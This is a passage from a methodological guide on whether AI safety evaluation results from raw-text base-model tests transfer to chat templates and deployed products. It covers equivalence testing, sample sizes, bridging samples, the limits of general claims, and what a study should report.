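For items that are simply right or wrong, the standard deviation of the differences is about √D, where D is the share of items whose result changes between conditions. If the true difference is zero, the number of items needed is

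n = ((1.645 + 1.28) × √D / margin)²

where the margin is a proportion, such as 0.05. If a fifth of the items change, a 5-point margin takes about 685 items and a 2-point margin about 4,300. Singh gives the same formula with 0.84 in place of 1.28 and describes it as having 80 per cent power. But both one-sided tests have to succeed, and with 0.84 they do so together only 60 per cent of the time. Singh's published sample sizes should therefore be about 39 per cent larger.

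The share of items whose results change is worth reporting separately from the overall rate. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 problems, yet 17.7 per cent of the answers changed between right and wrong, because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled. Similarly, a raw-text study and a chat study can find similar overall rates but identify different prompts as dangerous. Using the raw results to find and fix dangerous prompts therefore requires the results to match prompt by prompt.

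A margin in percentage points makes little sense for rare behaviours. If the raw rate is 4 per cent, a 5-point margin would count chat rates of zero and 8 per cent as both equivalent to it. A ratio is better, such as requiring the chat rate to be between half and twice the raw rate. If each condition has 1,000 prompts with one reply each, and the behaviour appears 40 times in raw text and 50 times in chat, the ratio is 1.25. Treating the samples as independent, its 90 per cent interval is about 0.9 to 1.8, which lies within the margin, so the result passes. With only 100 prompts per condition and counts of 4 and 5, the ratio is the same but the interval is about 0.4 to 3.7, so the result fails.

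The first and last conditions in a chain can differ substantially even if every step between them passes an equivalence test. If each of six steps raises the rate by 4 percentage points, every step could pass with a 5-point margin, but the total difference would be 24 points. The test therefore has to compare the first and last conditions directly.

### What a general claim has to match

An equivalence test covers only the prompts, models and settings it used, but claims about chat users usually go further. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, proposes describing both the study and the claim under five headings and comparing them line by line. The table does this for the example from the start of this reference, in which 300 of 1,000 raw continuations from a base model showed a worrying behaviour.

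| | The study | A claim about users |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Base model | Post-trained model with the product's software |
| Population | Continuations of one document | Replies to the requests people send |
| Conditions | Raw text, temperature 1 | Template, system prompt, product settings |
| Outcome | Worrying text from any speaker | Worrying behaviour by the assistant |
| Period | The days of the test | The months for which the claim should hold |

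Every line differs, and Reynolds argues that each difference needs its own evidence. A chain of conditions mainly addresses the difference in conditions, and it cannot make one document representative of what users ask.

Two sound studies may also fail, even together, to show that a deployed product is reliable. In Reynolds's example, a model in one study answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant texts, and lawyers in the other catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in a product's drafts. Neither study measured how often the product overlooks an important case. If it does so in a fifth of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations in the drafts, a fifth of the final documents are seriously wrong.

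Research on frames can have the same gap. One study might show that an open model behaves similarly in raw text and in its chat template, and another that a closed model behaves similarly in its chat template and in the company's product. Because the studies use different models, they don't establish how the closed model behaves in raw text or how the open model behaves in a product.

For a claim about chat models in general, Reynolds asks for replication across new model families, sites and periods, and warns against counting related models as independent. Chen and Xiao's three template comparisons cover only two families, because two of the models are Llamas. When the evidence is too limited for a broad claim, Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend narrowing the claim to what the evidence covers. For example, the data support "Style changed at least 28 per cent of decisions in three small open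 models, with and without a template", but not "AI hiring tools are unstable".

### When full testing costs too much

A researcher may object that nobody can afford to repeat a large study in seven conditions with hundreds of prompts each. This is often true, and a smaller bridging sample is a reasonable answer. The researcher picks a random subset of the original prompts, runs them in the nearest available version of the deployed chat setting, and uses the differences to correct the full result:

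estimated chat rate = raw rate on all prompts + average difference on the subset

Suppose the original study has 2,000 prompts and the bridge has 200. If the rates for individual prompts have a standard deviation of 30 points in each format and a correlation of 0.84 between formats, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, compared with 2.1 points for the 200 chat results alone. The raw data add this precision only because they predict the chat results well. If the correlation is below 0.5, the chat results alone give a more precise estimate, because the correction adds more noise than it removes.

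The subset has to be random. If a researcher tests only the prompts with the highest raw rates, some of those rates will have been high by luck and would be lower if the researcher repeated the raw test, so the drop could be mistaken for an effect of the template. To include more of the dangerous prompts, a researcher can sample them more heavily and weight the results to compensate, or repeat the raw test on the selected prompts and compare the chat results with the new figures.

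A bridge with 200 prompts is large enough to estimate how often a common behaviour occurs, or to test for equivalence within a margin of about 5 points. It is of little use for studying rare behaviours, because a behaviour with a true rate of 1.5 per cent could still produce no cases in 200 prompts. It also won't show which layer of the product caused a difference.

A correction measured on one model cannot be relied on for another. In the résumé study, the chat template lowered the flip rates of the two Llamas by 6 and 8 percentage points. Applying that correction to Gemma would have predicted a flip rate of about 29 per cent, but the measured rate was 46 per cent.

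For claims about model rankings, the number of models tested matters more than the number of prompts. Two unrelated tests will put three models in the same order one time in six by chance. *RehearsalBench* (2026) compared the ranking of 12 models on a benchmark about changes to companies with their ranking as forecasters of real changes. The rankings met all five criteria for agreement that the researchers had set in advance. The correlation was 0.92, but even with 12 models, the 95 per cent interval extended down to 0.50.

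If the only question is what users of a product will encounter, the raw study may be unnecessary. In what Reynolds calls replacement, the researcher samples the target setting directly and makes no claim about the original test. Users can learn more, at a lower cost, from 200 realistic conversations with the product than from 10,000 raw continuations.

### The least evidence for each claim

| Wording of the claim | Least evidence |
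|---|---|
| "The model can produce this in raw text." | Verified examples, with the prompt and settings |
| "The model also does this in chat." | Verified examples in the native template, and the number of prompts and replies it took to find them |
| "The rate in chat is about 10 per cent." | A direct measurement in chat on a sample of the relevant prompts, or a bridge with a known correlation, with an interval by prompt |
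| "The rate is the same in raw text and chat." | The same prompts in both, and an equivalence test with a margin set in advance |
| "Model A does this more than model B in chat." | Both models in their own templates, and an interval for the difference that excludes zero |
| "The ranking carries over to chat." | All the models in both formats, preferably ten or more, with an interval for the agreement |
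| "The change has the same direction of effect in chat." | Chat results with and without the change, and an interval that excludes zero |
| "The change has an equally large effect in chat." | Results with and without the change in both formats, and an equivalence test on the difference between the effects, on a scale chosen in advance |
| "Users of this product will encounter this." | Tests in the product or on recent real conversations, with the date and a list of the layers left out |
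| "Chat models do this." | The evidence for a single model, repeated in several unrelated families and with prompts from more than one source |

A study that lacks the evidence for one claim can usually support a weaker one. For example, if 32 prompts give a 90 per cent interval of −2.9 to 6.9 points for the difference between two rates, the researcher can report that a 15-point difference is very unlikely, but not that the rates are the same.

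### What to report

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed 52 studies with recommendations for AI evaluation and found that they complain far more about poor reporting than about poor execution. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) asks for results on individual items, because averages alone give outsiders too little evidence to check what a score means. Singh proposes a short standard for claims of equivalence: state the margin, run the paired test, report how many items changed, give the sample size the test required, and release the results for each item. For a study of transfer to chat, a full report includes:

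- **The claim**, worded as a level, a ranking or an effect, with the scale.
- **The models**, with exact versions, the stage of training and the dates of the test.
- **One rendered prompt for each condition**, including the system prompt and any prefill.
- **The decoding settings**: temperature, top-p, seeds, stop rule and token budget, with any values the provider fixed or may have ignored.
- **The items**: where they came from, how many there were, how the researcher chose them and how many replies each received.
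- **Unusable and truncated replies** in each condition, with the lowest and highest rates they allow.
- **The scoring**: the judge, its instructions, whether it was blind to the condition, and its agreement with human labels in each condition.
- **The results for each condition**, with intervals by prompt and the number of items that changed in each direction.
- **The equivalence margin**, the reason for it and the date the researcher set it.
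- **The missing layers** of the deployed chat setting, such as memory, filters or live tools.
- **The data for each item**, with a code that links the same item across conditions.
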